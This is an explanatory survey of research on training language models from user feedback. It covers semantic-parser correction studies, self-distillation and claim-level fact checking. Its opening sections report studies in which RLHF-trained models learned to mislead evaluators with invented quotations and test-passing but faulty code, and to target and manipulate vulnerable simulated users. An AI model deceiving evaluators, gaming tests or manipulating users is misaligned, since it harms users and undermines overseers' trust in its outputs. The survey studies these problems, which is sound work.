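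Evaluators of the reading task had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or irrelevant. After training, they were more coherent, and some included invented quotations with convincing statistics. The model's programs became harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. One program passed every test its evaluator tried but 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt.

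As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and reported major bugs, which they believe made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, and may account for a large part of the findings. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. Wen has defended the setup as realistic.

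One corrected experiment does not show what happened in the others, but the percentages in the table are best treated as unconfirmed until someone repeats them all. Even without bugs, the programming result would not generalise far, because a reward for passing two easy tests is much cruder than a model trained on human ratings. Chandna and colleagues say they do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Carroll had already published evidence for it.

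### Training on users who can be manipulated

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, some of whom could be manipulated into giving good ratings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive these users. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

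An invented example shows how targeting vulnerable users can raise a model's approval. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable, and that a normal answer gets a thumbs-up from 60% of all users, while a manipulative one gets it from 95% of vulnerable users and 10% of the rest. If a model manipulated everyone, its approval would drop from 60% to 11.7%. If it manipulated only the vulnerable users, its approval would rise to 60.7%. That rise is enough for training to favour targeting, but it would be hard to notice in an average. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations with the targeting model would have a 36% chance of seeing no manipulation.

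Williams and Carroll tried to prevent this by continuing safety training alongside the feedback and by having an AI judge filter out bad answers, but found neither method dependable. Their experiments show what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how often real users would reward manipulation. The best-known case involving real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is a sycophantic ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Williams and Carroll's experiments also concern manipulation in general, so they do not measure how much factual precision would fall.

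### Complaints in chat logs

Real users give vaguer feedback than simulated ones, and researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from it. Liu and colleagues studied replies in two collections of real conversations: LMSYS, from the Chatbot Arena website, where people go to test chatbots, and WildChat, from a free chatbot people used for everyday tasks.

Praise is a risky signal because training on it would reward some of the behaviour that developers try to prevent. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers read some of them and found users praising a model for complying with improper requests. In LMSYS, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to "jailbreak" the model, meaning to get it to break its safety rules.

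Finding the feedback is also difficult. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini search whole conversations for feedback and compared the results with their own labels. Only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of the feedback in the conversations. A method that uses the model's labels has to handle these errors as well as any mistakes in the users' feedback.

The researchers then compared several ways of training two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. The first was KTO, which made praised answers more likely and criticised answers less likely. The other methods trained the models to imitate new answers written by GPT-4o mini. It answered randomly chosen prompts, prompts whose original answers had drawn complaints, and those same prompts with the complaint included. GPT-4 scored the trained models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions written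 by people, and WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. Higher scores are better, and WildBench scores can be negative.

| Data | Training method | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS | KTO on praise and complaints | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
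| LMSYS | New answers, random prompts | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS | New answers, criticised prompts | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS | New answers that use the complaint | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| WildChat | New answers, random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat | New answers, criticised prompts | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
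| WildChat | New answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

KTO clearly helped Mistral when the data came from WildChat, but it left Vicuna's MT-Bench score almost unchanged and lowered its WildBench score. Imitating GPT-4o mini helped much more, even on random prompts, so most of that gain came from the stronger model rather than from the users.

The last two rows for each collection show the effect of the complaints themselves. Letting GPT-4o mini see the complaint raised the MT-Bench score in three of four comparisons and lowered the WildBench score in all four. The largest drop was from 51.7 to 31.8.

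Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are usually clear and complete, so a model does best by following them closely. Training on new answers that address a user's complaint may instead teach the model to guess at wishes the user has not expressed. Suppose a user asks for a plot and then asks for a label on the vertical axis. The new answer includes the label, but the model trains on it without seeing the second message. Guessing in this way helps when a request is vague but does harm when it is complete.

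None of these scores measures factual accuracy. GPT-4 judged overall quality, so even a clear gain could have come from better style.

### Revising answers with and without the complaint

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that user feedback is more useful than such results suggest, and that AI judges fail to detect the benefit. Besides their experiment with inserted errors, they took 1,000 real cases in which a user had complained about an answer. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B each revised every answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged whether each revision addressed the complaint.

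| Model revising the answer | Complaint resolved without seeing it | Complaint resolved after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The researchers also asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better overall, and it tended to prefer the one written without the complaint. When only the revision that used the complaint had resolved it, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that revision in 34% of the 215 cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of the 274 cases for Qwen. In the rest, it chose the other revision or called a tie.

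Differences in style seem to have made the judge more likely to miss errors. It preferred a sound answer to a nearly identical copy with one inserted error at least 96% of the time. But it often missed the error when comparing two separate revisions, which also differ in layout, tone and length. Revisions written without feedback contained a larger share of stylistic changes, while those written with feedback contained more substantive changes.

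Models were also worse at judging errors that they could not repair on their own. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it picked the repaired answer 87.7% of the time if it had been able to repair the same error unaided, but 72.2% of the time if it had needed feedback. AI judges may therefore be least reliable on the errors where user feedback helps most.

This could explain part of Liu and colleagues' results, since they used a reward model and GPT-4 as judges. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only whether models could revise an answer when shown the complaint. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, where a model must answer new questions without seeing a complaint. The harm that Liu and colleagues suspect, in which a model applies one user's wish to everyone, can arise only in training.

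The 89% and 53% rates also measure whether the revision did what the user wanted, which may not make the answer correct. If a user wrongly insists that Marie Curie's 1911 prize was in Physics, a revision that changes the answer to Physics would count as a success. The model that has read the complaint also has an advantage, because the grader checks its revision against that same complaint.

The grading of real complaints was also unreliable. When people checked the grading, their agreement with the grader was 0.81 for inserted errors but only 0.24 for 63 real complaints, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 34% and 54% figures depend on the same weak grading. The inserted errors give stronger evidence that the judge was biased, because the researchers knew what was wrong. When only one answer repaired the error, the judge chose it 54.6% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 80.9%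 for Qwen.

Finally, the experiment used only the 47.9% of complaints that passed the screening for personal wishes. A developer who trained on an unfiltered log would also train on the rest.

### Learning directly from the next message

Kleine Buening and colleagues do not sort messages into praise and complaints at all. Their method, called self-distillation, asks how the model's view of its own answer changes once it has read the user's reply. For each token of the answer, they calculate

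A_t = log(π(token t | question, reply) / π(token t | question))

where both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the answer. Training makes tokens with a positive A_t more likely and tokens with a negative A_t less likely.

Suppose a user responds to the Curie answer with "Wasn't the 1911 prize for chemistry?" The model originally gave "Physics" a probability of 0.6 but would give it 0.05 after reading the question. A_t is then log(0.05/0.6), about −2.5, so training strongly discourages the word. If the probability of "Warsaw" stays the same, its A_t is zero and training neither encourages nor discourages it. The method can therefore find the false claim in an answer without anyone marking it, provided the model interprets the reply correctly. When a user changed the subject, for example by following a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", A_t was close to zero throughout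 the answer.

The researchers trained four models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier work had selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares its answers with another model's, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard problems, mostly in maths and coding. Selecting conversations that contain feedback helped, since Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on the hard problems when trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations.

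Training Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the logged answers cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%, probably because some of the answers came from older and weaker models and many had left users dissatisfied.

Self-distillation also adapts a model to personal taste quickly. In one test, a simulated user liked concise, casual and simple answers. After 50 exchanges, the user preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. The instructions for judging the answers were to ignore factual correctness.

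The same speed could be dangerous when users are wrong. If someone wrongly "corrects" Chemistry to Physics and the model accepts the correction, A_t will be negative for Chemistry, the correct word. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish benign feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour.

### Separating corrections from preferences

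A single reply can also contain several kinds of feedback. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, have a model split each reply into parts and compare each part with the original request. Suppose that someone asks which Nobel Prizes Curie won and then writes: "The 1911 prize was in Chemistry. Could you put them in a table? And who was her husband?" The method, called SLIFT, would treat the three parts differently:

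- **Fix:** every fully valid answer must meet this requirement, as with the correction to Chemistry.
- **Spec:** some valid answers have this property but others do not, as with the table.
- **Null:** this part gives no reliable guidance about the original request, as with the question about Curie's husband.

SLIFT uses self-distillation to build the fixes into the model's default behaviour. A second component learns from the preferences. For each new question and draft answer, it either keeps the draft or suggests a change. Null parts have no effect on training.

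In real conversations, Qwen3-8B classified 19.4% of the parts as fixes, 42.9% as preferences and 37.7% as null. Treating every critical reply as a thumbs-down would erase these differences. When Li and colleagues trained on fixes and preferences in the same way, the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 scored about two points lower on both IFEval and AlpacaEval than with the full method. That fits the suggestion that Liu and colleagues' models lost points on WildBench because they applied individual wishes too widely.

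The researchers also compared training methods on MemoryBench, which tests whether models learn from earlier feedback. The users were simulated, and the scores are averages over four groups of tasks.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Imitation of preferred answers | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| DPO | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| Self-distillation from whole replies | 49.6 | 48.7 |
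| SLIFT | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Only SLIFT clearly improved both models. Its gains from real user feedback varied by test. After training on 15,000 real examples, Ministral 3 gained about 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, but its win rate against the logged answers, as judged by a reward model, rose by only about one point.

One reason for that small rise may be that real users give less usable feedback than simulated ones. Li and colleagues had a model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, identified the problem, and was specific enough to act on. The feedback met all three criteria on 97.0% of the simulated tasks and 50.4% of the real ones. The gap hardly narrowed when they compared similar tasks, so experiments with simulated users may exaggerate what a developer could gain from real conversations.

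SLIFT sorts feedback by how widely it should apply, but does not look up whether a correction is true. The model being trained does this sorting, so a false correction that it judges plausible could become part of its default behaviour.

### Tests of truthfulness and knowledge

Among these training experiments on real users' replies, only the two that used self-distillation included standard tests of knowledge. Both used MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 62.5% to 63.3% with the selected conversations and fell to 62.4% with the random ones. The other three models' scores changed by 0.3 points or less. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Ministral 3's score fell by about 0.1 points, and the component that suggests changes did not intervene on any of the 12,032 questions.

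Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. It scored 36.6% before training and 36.5% afterwards, a difference of about one question out of 817. This result supports the researchers' claim that the method preserves existing abilities. It provides no evidence that training on tens of thousands of user replies made the model more truthful, although the model did become better at following instructions and at producing answers that an AI judge preferred.

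The lack of improvement may partly reflect the subjects users complain about. Li and colleagues point out that their real conversations contained few tasks like the questions in MMLU-Pro. Correcting a claim about Curie's prizes teaches the model little that would help in a law or engineering exam. To detect whether the model learned from such corrections, researchers would need to test it on the corrected facts, using new questions and evidence that did not come from the users.

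Multiple-choice tests also can't measure factual precision in ordinary answers. They give the model a short list of options, whereas free writing lets it vary how many claims it makes and when it abstains. Qwen3-8B could keep the same score on both tests and still add several false claims to every biography it writes.

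## Experiments in which users check a semantic parse

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no verified answer, so it is hard to tell whether training on users' replies makes the chatbot more accurate. Questions to a database are easier to study because someone who knows SQL can write the correct query for each one. Researchers can then measure how often users misjudge a parse and whether training on those judgements improves the parser. These experiments test whether the system interpreted the question correctly. Testing the factual precision of text that a model wrote requires a different kind of parse.

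### From a user's check to a training target

1. A user asks a question, and a parser turns it into a query.
2. The system runs the query and shows the result, describes the query in plain words, or does both.
3. The user approves what they see, rejects it, marks the wrong part or explains the mistake.
4. The developer converts the response into a training target and retrains the parser.

The parser can learn to imitate a query that the user approves, but when the user rejects one, the parser still lacks the correct query. The early experiments dealt with this by paying someone to write the correct query, by learning from the parts that the user approved, or by working out the correct query from the user's own words.

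### Approving or rejecting a result

Iyer and colleagues tested the loop on a live system for searching a database of academic papers. They started without any real questions, so they wrote 22 templates, each pairing a question pattern with a SQL pattern. They filled these in to make 640 examples, then expanded the set to 1,746 by replacing words with paraphrases. In each of three stages, ten new users, all computer science graduate students, asked at least ten questions apiece, and the researchers retrained the parser before the next stage.

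To help users judge a result, the system highlighted the names it had recognised, for example marking "ICRA" as a venue, and where possible showed another question that would produce the same query. Users could answer "correct", "wrong types" (the system had misread a name), "incomplete result", "wrong result" or "can't tell". The researchers counted "incomplete result" as an approval, because it meant that the query was right but the database lacked some of the data. A hired worker wrote the correct SQL for every question without an approval.

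The share of queries that users approved rose from 25% in the first stage to 53.7% in the second and 63.5% in the third. Each stage had new users and questions of similar complexity, so practice and easier questions don't explain the rise. But the experiment does not separate the effect of users' approvals from that of the worker's SQL. Three quarters of the first-stage questions went to the worker, so the early improvement probably came more from the worker's expert labels than from users' approvals.

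In the last stage, users marked 6.1% of the correct queries as wrong and 6.3% of the incorrect ones as right. When a user rejects a correct query, the worker writes a query that the system already had, whereas a wrong query that a user approves enters the training data. With the approval rate, these error rates imply that about 65% of the queries were correct, that 3% of the approved queries were wrong, and that 11% of the rejected ones were right.

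The 6.3% may overstate how careful users were. In that stage, 22.3% of the queries did not run, and few people would mistake a failed query for a correct answer. If the 6.3% includes the failed queries, users approved about 18% of the wrong queries that did run.

Iyer and colleagues also simulated perfect users on a standard set of questions about US geography. When they retrained the parser after every 150 questions, 70.2% of the questions needed a written query. Retraining after every 50 cut this to 54.3%, because the parser could use each batch of corrections sooner.

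### Marking parts of a query

When a user rejects a whole query, the rejection doesn't show which parts were right. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing*, trained a parser on judgements of individual parts. They first trained it on 2,000 questions about OpenStreetMap with correct queries, then had it parse 1,000 more. Five of the new queries were invalid. Nine users checked the other 995 through the interface of yes-or-no statements, with one user per query. They took less than ten seconds each on 728 of them. The statements covered eight types of information, including the town, the kind of place, the distance, and whether the question asked for a count.

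Users approved every statement in 531 queries. A developer who imitated only those would discard the other 464, even if each contained a single error. Lawrence and Riezler instead trained the parser to maximise

(1/n) Σ_t Σ_j δ_{t,j} log π(y_{t,j} | x_t, y_{t,1}, …, y_{t,j−1})

where n is the number of logged queries, x_t is a question and y_{t,j} is token j of the query that the parser wrote for it. The feedback δ_{t,j} is 1 if the user approved the statement containing that token and 0 if not.

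Suppose someone asks "How many hotels are there in Paris?" and the parser writes a query that counts restaurants. The user approves the town and the count but rejects the kind of place. Training then makes the tokens for "Paris" and "count" more likely and ignores the one for "restaurant". It does not make "hotel" more likely, because the user's feedback does not include the correct token. The parser has to learn that token from other questions.

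Training on a fixed log has a further problem, which is easiest to see with feedback on whole queries. The simplest objective is the average of δ_t π(y_t|x_t), where δ_t is 1 for an approved query and 0 for a rejected one. Take a log with one of each, both with a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.25. If the parser raises both probabilities to 0.8, the average rises to 0.4, although the parser has become more likely to repeat its mistake. Reweighting corrects for this by dividing by the total probability of the logged queries:

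Σ_t δ_t π(y_t|x_t) / Σ_t π(y_t|x_t)

This ratio is 0.5 before and after the change. It becomes 0.62 if only the approved query rises to 0.8, and 0.71 if only the rejected one falls to 0.2.

The denominator covers the entire log, so recalculating it at every training step would be too slow. Lawrence and Riezler instead calculate it from a slightly older copy of the parser, which they update periodically, and call this "one-step-late" reweighting. In the example, this shortcut loses much of the benefit because the old denominator is constant during each step. It changes the size of the step but not its direction, so nothing lowers the probability of the rejected query. They acknowledge that the shortcut loses its formal justification and defend it by its results.

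They also simulated feedback on 22,765 questions by comparing every token with the correct query. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of all questions the parser answered correctly with the share of its non-empty answers that were correct.

| Training on feedback | 995 queries, human feedback | 22,765 queries, simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Imitating fully approved queries | 57.79 | 63.22 |
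| Whole queries | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| Whole queries, reweighted | 58.01 | 62.91 |
| Tokens | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| Tokens, reweighted | 58.44 | 64.41 |

With human feedback, the best method gained one point, a small but statistically significant improvement over both the original parser and imitation. With simulated feedback, the gain was nearly seven points, but there was 23 times as much feedback and it contained no mistakes, so the experiment does not show how much feedback from real users would help at that scale. Imitating approved queries accounted for 5.8 of those points, so marking parts of a query seems to matter less when accurate approvals are abundant.

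### Corrections in the user's own words

The user can explain in a sentence that they wanted hotels, which a yes-or-no mark can't convey. Labutov and colleagues built a second parser to interpret such sentences so that they could be used for training. They showed crowdworkers questions about emails and people's careers, each with a plain-English version of a parse, and asked how the workers would correct the system in conversation. They collected 4,321 replies.

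The task parser uses only the question u to assign each possible parse y a probability P(y|u). The feedback parser also uses the reply f and the original parse ŷ to assign the probability P(y|u, f, ŷ). For each logged question, the system searches for the parse with the highest product of the two probabilities and trains both parsers to give that parse a higher probability.

In the example of Brad's jobs before September 10th, the user replied asking for a count. Suppose the task parser gives a probability of 0.3 to counting his jobs after that date and 0.2 to counting those before it. The feedback parser, which takes the reply as input, gives them 0.1 and 0.7. The products are 0.03 and 0.14, so both parsers train on counting the jobs before that date. Later, the task parser handles new questions without a reply.

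The researchers first trained both parsers on 300 questions with correct parses, since otherwise the feedback parser might learn to ignore the replies and match the task parser's output. On 1,285 test questions, the full method beat every alternative, and its lead grew as the researchers added questions with feedback, up to 1,700. Telling the system only that its original parse was wrong helped much less than giving it the reply. A parser trained on its own guesses eventually got worse.

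The system rules out the original parse during its search. That makes sense if the user's complaint is justified, and Labutov and colleagues designed the method for feedback on wrong parses. But in everyday use, if a user complained about a correct parse, the system would discard it and train on a wrong one.

A system can also use the reply to repair the current query without retraining the parser. *Speak to your Parser* (Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah, 2020) introduced the SPLASH dataset for this purpose. It starts from wrong queries that the Seq2Struct parser produced for Spider, a benchmark with questions about 200 databases. A program turned each query into a list of steps in English, using 57 templates that covered 85% of Spider's queries. Ten annotators, who did not need to know SQL, then wrote corrections such as "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations". This took about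 six minutes per query.

In a sample of 200 corrections, 81.5% fully described the repair, 13.5% described part of it, and 5% just restated the question. Annotators mostly gave incomplete corrections when a query had many errors. Even with good corrections, the best model repaired only 25.2% of the queries. Its success rate fell to 5.6% when the researchers shuffled the corrections among the questions, so it was using their content. Without feedback, switching to the parser's second choice repaired 11.9%.

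Elgohary, Meek and colleagues (2021), in *NL-EDIT*, trained a model to output a list of edits, such as replacing one column with another, instead of a new query. It repaired 41.2% of the SPLASH queries. A version that never saw the corrections repaired 19.8%, so it had learned to fix some of Seq2Struct's recurring mistakes without them. NL-EDIT reduced the number of errors in 72.4% of the queries but increased it in 16.9%.

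The researchers then collected corrections for the mistakes of three better parsers and applied the same model to them.

| Parser | Accuracy alone | Wrong queries repaired by NL-EDIT | Accuracy after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Struct | 41.3% | 41.2% | 61.6% |
| EditSQL | 57.6% | 28.0% | 66.6% |
| TaBERT | 65.2% | 22.7% | 71.1% |
| RAT-SQL | 69.7% | 21.3% | 74.0% |

NL-EDIT's benefit shrank from 20.3 points to 4.3 with a better parser, which left fewer queries to repair. NL-EDIT also repaired a smaller share of those queries. Elgohary and colleagues suspect that the remaining errors were harder to locate because they were in complex queries with long explanations. NL-EDIT had also been trained only on Seq2Struct's errors and artificial ones.

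Yan, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing*, addressed that mismatch by training a language model to write corrections when given the wrong query and the right one. They added about 2,400 simulated corrections of EditSQL's mistakes to the human data. Their repair model fixed 29.2% of EditSQL's wrong queries, up from 25.7%, and 33.1% of Seq2Struct's, up from 31.2%. Corrections from fixed templates did not produce this gain, so natural wording seems to matter. When they kept only a small part of the human corrections and simulated the rest, the repair model did about as well as with the full human set.

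Simulation requires the correct query, so it only works for questions that an expert has already answered. Yan and colleagues also left out cases where the repair involved adding or removing an entire subquery, because human feedback on these was very noisy. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the most serious misunderstandings.

### Asking only about uncertain steps

People will not check every part of every query for long. The method in *An Imitation Game for Learning Semantic Parsers from User Interaction* reduces the work by asking the user only about steps to which the parser gives a probability below 95%. In one example, the parser has to count the schools and club teams of the basketball player Jalen Rose. Its prediction of what to count is above the threshold, but its prediction of which column to search for his name is below it, so it offers the user a choice of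 columns. The user picks "Player", and the parser continues.

The parser then trains on the user's choices and on its own confident steps, with equal weight. If the user picks "none of the above", that step gets zero weight. Including the confident steps gives the parser far more data, but it also means the parser trains on any mistake it made confidently.

The researchers derived an upper limit on the cost of those mistakes. For queries of T steps and N rounds of training, the expected number of errors is at most

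T [ε + (2Tℓ_max/N) Σ_i e_i] + a constant

where ε is the lowest average error that this type of parser could reach on its training data, ℓ_max is the largest loss on a single step, and e_i is the probability that the parser in round i makes a mistake without asking. With expert labels for every step, the corresponding expression is just Tε. The possible extra cost grows in proportion to the rate of confident mistakes and to the square of the query's length. The proof requires a convex loss, which neural networks do not have, so the formula is only a guide to what happens in practice.

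The experiments used WikiSQL, a collection of relatively simple questions with 56,355 training examples. A parser that started from 10% of these examples reached 77.6% accuracy, compared with 79.4% for one trained on expert labels, and needed less than a tenth as many annotations. Starting from 5% gave 76.1%. Starting from 1% gave much worse results, as expected from the formula, because a weak parser makes more confident mistakes. The gap to expert labels was also larger on the more complex queries in Spider.

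An idealised version that asked users exactly when the parser was wrong matched expert labels with 6% of the annotations. Better confidence estimates would therefore help a lot, but the researchers found that neural parsers tend to be overconfident and that more training data did not fix this. The users were simulated and always chose correctly, so real users would probably do worse.

### User feedback with large language models

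Developers have since replaced all of these parsers. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) puts the accuracy of recent large language models on benchmarks like Spider at roughly 85%. Many systems now correct themselves without a person. *Exploring the Landscape of Text-to-SQL with Large Language Models* (2025) describes systems that run a query, read the error message or the result, and revise the query until it works. This deals well with queries that fail to run, but a query can run and still have the wrong meaning, for example by counting restaurants instead of hotels. According to *ReEx-SQL* (2025), the method reduces errors of meaning only to some extent.

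People also know things that aren't written down, such as which of two similar tables their company uses. *Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL* (Cook, Patel and colleagues, 2025) stores such knowledge in a memory instead of retraining the model. GPT-4o writes a query, receives a comment such as "You should select from the table 'frpm', not schools", and tries again until the query is right. It then saves the question and the final query, along with general lessons, reusable pieces of SQL and facts about the database. For each new question, it looks up similar entries.

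On new questions about the same 11 databases, accuracy rose from 32.4% to 51.3%. The same system reached 49.4% when it stored only questions and correct queries, so most of the gain did not depend on the lessons. In a simpler version that did not work step by step, adding the lessons to the stored queries lowered accuracy from 47.0% to 43.7%. The comments still helped indirectly, because the model used them to arrive at many of the correct queries it stored.

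The "human" in this experiment was another copy of GPT-4o that could see the correct query. Cook and colleagues did not test mistaken feedback, and they warn that memory entries can become unreliable when the structure of a database changes. However, a developer who discovers a bad entry can delete it, which is an advantage over retraining.

Studies with real people are less encouraging. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* tested 20 people who knew SQL. Those who used a language model to write queries got 46% of them right, while those who wrote SQL by hand got 64%. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it narrows to 14 points if one of the language-model sessions is excluded. The language-model group spent their time checking whether the generated SQL matched what they meant instead of writing it. The study also cites an earlier experiment in which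 interactive tools for repairing queries gave users no significant advantage over editing the SQL directly.

Other researchers are trying to make the checking easier. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) presents users with a series of visual choices that each rule out some possible queries, and lets them reverse any choice. Its 12 participants all had some familiarity with SQL. *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026) recruited 16 people, half of them with less than a year of experience, to compare debugging with and without a language model. Most of the evidence about people who cannot read SQL at all comes from the older experiments.

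As with factual claims, complaints are less likely to be correct when the parser is more accurate. At the error rates Iyer and colleagues measured, about 73% of complaints would be correct for a parser with 85% accuracy, but only 45% for one with 95%.

### How users misjudge parses

| Study | Who judged | Correct parses marked wrong | Wrong parses marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iyer and colleagues, last stage | Computer science students | 6.1% | 6.3% |
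| Elgohary and colleagues, SPLASH | Screened annotators | 3.6% | About 0.3% |
| Labutov and colleagues | Crowdworkers | About 4% of all feedback | About 1% of all feedback |

The last row uses a different denominator. As shares of all feedback, the students' false complaints are about 4% and their false approvals about 2%, close to the crowdworkers' figures.

The 0.3% for SPLASH is an estimate. Annotators approved 279 queries that differed from the reference query, and a manual check found that 95.5% of these were equivalent to the reference, so approving them was correct. That leaves about 13 false approvals among some 4,700 wrong queries. The instructions told annotators that something was wrong with the steps, which would have made them look harder for errors. They also had far more time than Lawrence and Riezler's users, who typically took a few seconds. Those users approved 53% of the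 queries they checked, whereas 46% of the queries in the larger simulated log matched the reference exactly. Some of the difference probably comes from equivalent queries and some from missed errors.

Labutov and colleagues found that false approvals became more common as questions became more complex, while false complaints hardly changed. The remaining errors of accurate parsers tend to be in complex queries, where users are more likely to approve a wrong parse.

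Users sometimes approve a wrong query because its result looks plausible. If a user asks for papers at the 2016 meeting of ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, and the system lists the papers from every year, each entry looks like the right kind of answer. A number, such as the count of hotels in Paris, is even harder to judge. In *An Imitation Game for Learning Semantic Parsers from User Interaction*, training on approvals of results worked less well than asking about parts of the query, mainly because some wrong queries happened to return the right result.

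Showing the query in words avoids this only if the words reveal the error. The SPLASH templates assume that a query links tables through their standard identifiers, as more than 96% of Spider's queries do. If a parser linked two tables differently, the explanation could still look normal. Iyer and colleagues also showed users another question with the same query, which carries a different risk because those questions come from training data that includes queries earlier users approved. Suppose someone wrongly approves a list of all ACL papers as the answer to a question about 2016. The next person who asks about a single year might get the same faulty query, and seeing the earlier question beside it could make the system seem to have understood.

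Gaps in the database instead make users reject correct queries. They were the main cause of false complaints in the last stage of Iyer and colleagues' experiment, especially for questions that asked for a count or another summary. A user who expects 40 papers and sees 25 cannot tell whether the query is wrong or 15 papers are missing. Many users chose "wrong result" instead of "incomplete result". A correct query may also return nothing, as 5% of the reference queries did in a standard test set about flights. Separate buttons for "you misunderstood me" and "the data is incomplete" help only users who know what the database should contain.

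Some questions have no exact parse. People ask for hotels "near" a station or "in walking distance" of it, but a query needs a definite distance. A user who thinks the chosen distance is too long can reject a reasonable parse, or approve it and teach the parser one person's idea of "near". Lawrence and Riezler's dataset allows only four types of question, about how many places there are, where they are, whether one exists, and details such as a name or website. It cannot express "Which hotel in Paris is the quietest?", so every parse of that question would be wrong, and marking the errors would not lead to a right one. The same problem can arise when developers generate the training questions automatically. Iyer and colleagues cite an experiment with a calendar in which such a method could not have produced 48% of users' questions. The zero weight for "none of the above" keeps a parser from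 learning a wrong answer in these cases, but none of these experiments trained a parser to abstain.

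## Breaking a model's text into checkable claims

A database query has parts that a user can approve or reject, but a chatbot's biography of Marie Curie is running text, so someone has to split it into separate claims before a person or program can judge them. Mistakes in the splitting distort the feedback that follows, because judges can mark only the claims they are given.

### From free text to a score

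Suppose that a model writes: "Marie Curie was a brilliant physicist. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and won the same prize alone eight years later." Most systems process such text in six steps:

1. Split it into short claims, such as "She won the same prize alone eight years later".
2. Restore the context, which turns this claim into "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics alone in 1911".
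3. Discard opinions, such as the word "brilliant".
4. Find evidence for each claim, for example on Wikipedia.
5. Give each claim a verdict, such as "supported" or "not supported".
6. Compute a score, usually the share of claims that the evidence supports.

Min and colleagues set the pattern for checking text claim by claim in 2023, when they scored biographies with FActScore. InstructGPT drafted a list of each biography's claims and annotators revised it. Other annotators then marked each claim as supported by Wikipedia, unsupported or irrelevant. Two people labelled a tenth of the biographies, and they agreed on 96% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies, 90% in ChatGPT's and 88% in PerplexityAI's. Splitting sentences into claims was worthwhile because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

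Some verdicts were wrong despite high agreement between annotators. When the researchers re-examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, annotators had mislabeled three, and five were opinions, often copied from Wikipedia. Another seven counted as errors mostly because Wikipedia lacked a fact it should have mentioned.

Min and colleagues also automated the judging of claims. When ChatGPT judged claims from memory, it put InstructGPT's precision at 82.1%, almost twice the 42.5% that people found. Retrieving Wikipedia passages first brought the estimates much closer to the human scores. The best method for each of the three systems came within 1.4 percentage points of the human score, although no single method was best for all three.

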